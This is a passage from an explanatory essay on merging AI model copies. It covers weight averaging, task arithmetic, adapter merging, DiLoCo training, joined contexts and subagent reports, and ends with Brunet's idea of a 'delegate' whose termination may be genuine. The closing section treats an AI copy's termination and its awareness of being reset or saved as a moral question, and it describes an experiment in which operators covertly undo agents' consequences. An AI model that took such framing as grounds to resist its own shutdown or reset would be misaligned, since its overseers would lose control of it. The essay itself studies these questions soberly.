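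| B | 0.30 | 0 | +0.08 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.20 | +0.06 | −0.06 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At weight C, the copies' changes go in opposite directions and cancel out, so the merged model keeps the original value there whatever the value of λ. A later method, TIES, finds the majority direction of change for each weight and drops the changes that go the other way, which preserves some copies' learning but discards some of what the others learned.

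Merging copies by averaging their weights works much better if the copies started with the same weights. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, each network on its own 600 examples, and then averaged each pair's weights. The averaged network read digits poorly when the pair had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same random weights, it did better on the full set of digits than either network alone. Networks that start differently may use the same unit for different jobs, such as detecting a loop in one and a straight stroke in the other, so the averaged unit may do neither job well.

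Ilharco and colleagues trained eight copies of an image model, each on a different task, such as recognising cars, traffic signs or places in satellite photographs. When they added the changes from two copies to the original model, the merged model kept an average of 98.9 per cent of the accuracy that the separate copies had on their own tasks. The best merge of all eight kept 91.2 per cent. The changes from different copies were nearly orthogonal, like the memory cues that share no cells. The biggest exceptions were between similar tasks, such as those that involved reading digits.

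Subtracting a copy's changes also works. The same researchers trained a copy of a language model on abusive comments, then subtracted the resulting change from the original model. The share of its output that a classifier rated as toxic fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, and its general command of English barely suffered. An original that regretted a merge could therefore have the copy's changes removed. Olmy, the character who feared that his partial might come back contaminated, did not have this option. The subtraction would be exact if somebody had kept the list of changes and the merged model had learned nothing since.

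Merging can also help when strangers trained the copies for unrelated purposes. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) combined up to twelve such models and often got one that beat the best of them on general tests. Merging methods that moved the weights far from the common starting point caused the models to lose earlier knowledge. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, which drew on nearly 1,000 adapters that users had posted online. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the model's own weights stay fixed. Merged adapters improved on the unmodified model but did little better than a new adapter trained on the data the researchers had used to tune the merge.

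### Copies that merge while they learn

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton thinks merging gives digital minds an enormous advantage over people. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) contrasts teaching, which he calls slow and painful, with the way thousands of identical digital agents can study different data and share what they learn by averaging. According to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, he said in a 2025 talk that this makes them "millions of times more efficient than us" at sharing information.

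Ordinary training of large models supports his view in one respect. Many copies of the model train on different text and combine their updates after every step. But these copies never train separately for more than one step, so they hardly diverge. The DiLoCo method is a better test because its copies train separately for tens or hundreds of steps before they merge. Each copy then continues from the merged weights.

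Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, point out that the simplest version of this procedure is repeated task arithmetic. They trained a model with 178 million weights by dividing a fixed amount of text among copies that merged every 30 steps, and they varied the number of copies. They also tried IsoLoCo, an improved method that keeps the few strongest directions of change from outweighing the rest. The table compares the model's final error in predicting text with its error after ordinary training.

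| Copies | DiLoCo | IsoLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About the same | 1.0% lower |
| 8 | 2.4% higher | 0.3% higher |
| 32 | 6.8% higher | 3.9% higher |
| 128 | 16.5% higher | 9.7% higher |

How long the copies train apart also matters. With eight copies that merged every 240 steps, DiLoCo's error was 4.4 per cent higher than in ordinary training. Merging may not cause all of the added error, since each copy also reads less text per step when there are more copies. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) traces part of the problem to what happens inside each copy before averaging.

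Merging works better with larger models. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found that above several billion weights, two copies trained this way beat ordinary training. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team trained a model of 5 billion weights as eight copies, merging each portion of the weights every 24 steps. The model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training.

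No copy in the Google system is the original. Each copy replaces its own weights with the merged weights as they arrive and continues from there. If one copy's hardware fails, the others merge without it. After a long failure, the failed copy catches up by taking another copy's current state, and presumably loses whatever it had learned since its last merge.

So Hinton is right about copies that merge often. His thousands of agents are a harder case if they spend a long time apart, since even 128 copies lost a good deal in the small model. A merge does move billions of numbers, while a sentence carries very little information. But his figure of millions seems to measure how much information moves, rather than how much of a copy's learning survives the merge, which depends on what the copy learned.

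### Skills, facts and episodes

Recognising traffic signs is a skill, and the merges described so far mostly combined skills or general knowledge of language. Ana's copy would also want the merged mind to know who wrote the letters and to remember finding out.

*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) suggests that training models separately for longer can make them harder to merge. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues trained eight specialist image models for different lengths of time and merged the eight at each length. Between 256 and 2,048 training steps, the specialists' own accuracy rose from 88.4 to 90.0 per cent, but the accuracy of the model merged from them by task arithmetic fell from 72.7 to 69.8 per cent. Late training went mostly into memorising a small number of hard, unusual examples. To fit them, each specialist adjusted its weights in odd ways that interfered with the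 others' adjustments when the models were merged. More than half of the examples that the specialists got right and the merged model got wrong were among the hardest 30 per cent. Yet leaving the hard examples out of training made the merged models worse.

A day's work is full of details like these. If this pattern holds there too, a merge might well carry over a copy's improved skill at reading old handwriting but lose its memory of the one odd phrase that identified the writer.

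Merging works even less well for facts from particular documents. In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adapter on each of several hundred documents. For each question, they retrieved the documents most likely to help and averaged those documents' adapters. The TechQA questions are about technical support notes, and the FinQA questions require calculations from company reports.

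| What the model had | TechQA score | FinQA score |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 21.1 | 2.9 |
| One adapter | 57.4 | 34.5 |
| Three adapters, averaged | 23.5 | 4.9 |
| One adapter trained on all the documents | 40.0 | 13.0 |

With just three adapters merged, the model did little better than one that had never seen the documents. Averaging cuts each adapter to a third of its strength, which probably hurt, but more elaborate merging methods brought no significant improvement. Larger adapters didn't help either. The last row shows that a single adapter could hold much more than the merged one did, so much of the loss came from the merging. The researchers did not test skills, and their models were mid-sized, with 8 and 12 billion weights.

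A merged model may retain facts from both copies but fail to combine them. Suppose one copy learns that Marta Lind wrote the letters, the other learns that Marta Lind died in Trieste, and somebody trains an adapter for each copy and adds the two together. To answer where the writer of the letters died, the merged model has to connect the two facts, which a person who had read both sets of papers would do easily. According to *Pause Recycling LoRAs and Prioritize Mechanisms to Uncover Limits and Effectiveness* (2025), adding adapters does not produce this connection. The result is a blend of the answers each adapter would have given by itself, and neither adapter contains both facts. A model that reasons in writing might avoid the problem by recalling one fact and then the other.

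None of these experiments tested whether a merged model could recall an episode, such as what a copy was doing at 15:00 and what it did next. The closest test is LongHealth, which Rakotonirina and colleagues also used. It has questions about long fictional patient records, and some are about the order of events. Without any record, the model scored 37.5, mostly by guessing among five options and ruling some out. With ten merged adapters, it scored between 40 and 49. The merged weights therefore did badly even at answering questions about a patient's file, and remembering an episode from the inside requires more than that.

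Researchers are trying to merge at an earlier stage. Some recent systems use a second network to turn a document into an adapter in a single pass, without training on that document. *Latent Merger* (2026) combines such a system's compressed descriptions of several documents before the system turns them into weights. This makes sense if the problem is adding up finished adapters that were made independently.

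### Joining contexts

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For every token in the context, the computer stores intermediate results that the model uses to choose the next token. Copies with the same weights can use each other's stored results, because the numbers represent the same things in every copy.

Yang, An and colleagues use this in *Multiverse* (2025), which lets a model split its reasoning. The model first writes a plan that divides the problem into parts, then works on all the parts at once in branches that can read the shared beginning but not one another. When the branches finish, the computer puts their stored results side by side, and the model continues with access to everything the branches wrote.

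This is close to Parfit's physics exam, where one mind ends up with both calculations. Nobody has to change any weights or decide what to keep.

In *Hogwild! Inference* (2025), Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues keep the branches connected throughout. Several copies write to a shared store at the same time, and each can read the others' words almost as soon as they appear. If one copy detects that another is already doing its part, it can switch to something else. Existing reasoning models could do this without extra training. Because the copies have little chance to diverge, the arrangement is more like the brain link that Sotala and Valpola propose than like a merge at the end of the day.

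In the example of the letters and the catalogue, a joined context would give one model both Marta Lind's name and her death in Trieste, so it could answer the question that the model with added adapters could not. It would also have the order in which each copy did things, including its wrong guesses. Is this remembering, or only reading? While a language model's weights stay fixed, the context is its only record of a session, so a copy at the end of its day has no other access to its own morning. The rejoined model has nearly the same access to that morning as the copy did, which is not true of Ana when she reads a report.

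The model cannot check which copy did the work described in the text. If somebody typed an invented branch in the right format, the model would read that as its own earlier work too. The text shows at most that some copy did these things, much as a quasi-memory shows only that someone had the remembered experience.

Joined contexts also get long. If two copies each write 100,000 tokens, the model that takes over has 200,000 to consult, and a thousand copies would leave it 100 million. Compressing each context first is one remedy. Besides adapters, Rakotonirina and colleagues tested two ways of compressing a document's stored results. With one of them, Cartridges, the LongHealth score rose from 70.8 with one document to 83.2 with ten, probably because ten were more likely to include the right patient. The score with ten was still 76.5 when the documents were compressed to a hundredth of their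 original size. The other method, Compaction, did very well with a single document, but its TechQA score dropped from 65.4 with one to 26.4 with ten. Cartridges seem to combine better because the researchers trained them in a way that lets them work side by side. However, they also made the model about 6 per cent worse on general tests, chiefly at writing code.

A merge of contexts lasts only as long as somebody keeps the merged context. The session doesn't change the weights, so a new copy started without that context has no information about Marta Lind. To store the day's events in the weights, somebody has to train the model on them. Training one model on both copies' transcripts at least avoids having to add together separate weight changes.

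### Reports from subagents

In practice most copies end with neither kind of merge. A model working on a large job will often start a subagent, a copy with a fresh context and a single task. For example, a subagent searching a few hundred files for the cause of a fault might read 150,000 tokens, follow several false leads and report the faulty line in 500 tokens. The main model adds those 500 tokens to its context. The system then discards the rest, largely to keep the main model's context short enough for the next task.

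Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, points out that whoever writes a summary has to decide what matters before knowing what anybody will ask. If the subagent leaves out that two of the files had the wrong date, and this turns out to be important a week later, questioning the main model will not recover it. Menon is writing about agents that summarise their own old conversations when space runs out, so an agent can lose details of its own earlier conversations in this way without being copied.

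The main model will probably believe a subagent's report, as a reader would believe Parfit's letter under the razor, but it can't check the steps behind it unless the system saved a transcript.

If the subagent's transcript was saved, the choice between a report and a merge can wait. Ana's technicians had to hurry because both brains kept changing. A saved transcript doesn't change, so a model with the same weights can read it a year later and be in the same position the subagent was in when it stopped. A newer model could also read the text, but not the old stored results.

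### A firm that takes its copies back

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines merging on a far larger scale in his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*. In it, a "mega-Sundar", an AI version of Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, keeps making specialised copies of itself and reabsorbing what they learn. It would take in every customer conversation and engineering decision through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to its weights, whereas a human chief executive sees filtered reports. Patel expects the tacit knowledge of millions of copies to be "perfectly preserved". He is writing about future systems that can do almost any human job, and says he is only 25 per cent sure that the essay is roughly right.

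None of Patel's three routes does this today. Summaries leave things out by design. Joined contexts preserve the most, but a million copies that each wrote 100,000 tokens would produce 100 billion, so the central model would have to compress them drastically or process only a few. Many of the copies would also be smaller, specialised models with different weights, and a model can't directly use stored results from one whose weights differ from its own. In the weight-editing route, averaging three adapters lost most of what each contained.

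Patel may still be right about what matters to a firm. In a footnote, he suggests that such firms might want their AIs to keep communicating in tokens, because compressing a message forces the sender to decide what is worth saying. A company can do very well with conclusions alone, but a copy that hoped to wake up in mega-Sundar would also need what the compression left out.

### Brunet's delegate

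In *Identity from the Outside*, a preprint about AI clones of people's personalities, Brunet (2026) treats a copy that ends in a report as a distinct kind of thing, which he calls a delegate. A delegate starts with only the parts of the original's state that its task requires, and it runs once, for a limited time. At the end it writes a "testament", a final report with a fixed size limit. The original then reads the testament as one more event in its day.

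Brunet places reports and merges on a single scale of bandwidth, meaning how much the copy may pass on, from a short testament to a complete merge. As the limit rises, less of the copy's day is lost, but the original has more to reconcile with its own day. He stresses that the limit causes the loss. A delegate with no limit could hand over a complete log, but under a tight limit it can state only its results and lessons, without the long history that produced them. He thinks a complete merge is also possible, though it has to settle conflicts and can't turn two separate histories into one.

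The scale suits language models better than people. However long a report Ana's copy wrote, she would only have read about its day, so a merge has to differ in kind from even the longest report. For a language model there is no such difference, because the same weights can read the complete log of a session, which is all the copy itself had to work from. Brunet's use of *Kiln People* has the same problem as Ana's case, because he puts the clay copies' upload at the low end of the scale, as a testament, while in the novel the original remembers the golem's day from the inside.

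Brunet thinks a delegate's termination can be genuine even if it leaves a good testament. He sets out two conditions under which a delegate is briefly an individual. First, it must have information about whether anyone can save, copy or reset it, and that information must affect how it acts. Second, what happens to it must have lasting consequences for the goals, resources or commitments that guide its behaviour, and nobody can be able to roll those consequences back. If both conditions hold, he writes, "Its termination is then a genuine termination." This conflicts with how Hanson's ems view spurs. Brunet adds that "disposable individual" would then be a moral category, and that researchers should take a position on the status of such agents before making many of them.

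His argument sets consciousness aside and considers only what an observer could detect. Whether language models have experiences is unsettled. *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (Kalvapalle, 2025) reports that Hinton says they can, while his former student Nick Frosst ranked them between a rock and a tree.

The subagent that searched the files probably fails Brunet's test. It has little to lose, and if it goes wrong, the system can start another from the same point. A delegate that spent a month negotiating for someone, made promises in its own name and knew that no one would restore it would come much closer to passing. Brunet proposes an experiment to find out what makes the difference. Some agents would believe that their operators could reset them and others would not, and the operators would secretly undo the consequences for half of each group.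 He predicts that caution and commitment will depend on what the agent believes, regardless of whether the operators undo the consequences.

If he is right, saving a delegate's final state without telling it would not change its behavior, though somebody could later resume or merge it. The delegate would still write its testament expecting to end, as Ana's copy might at 17:59 if nobody had told it about the machine that runs at midnight.
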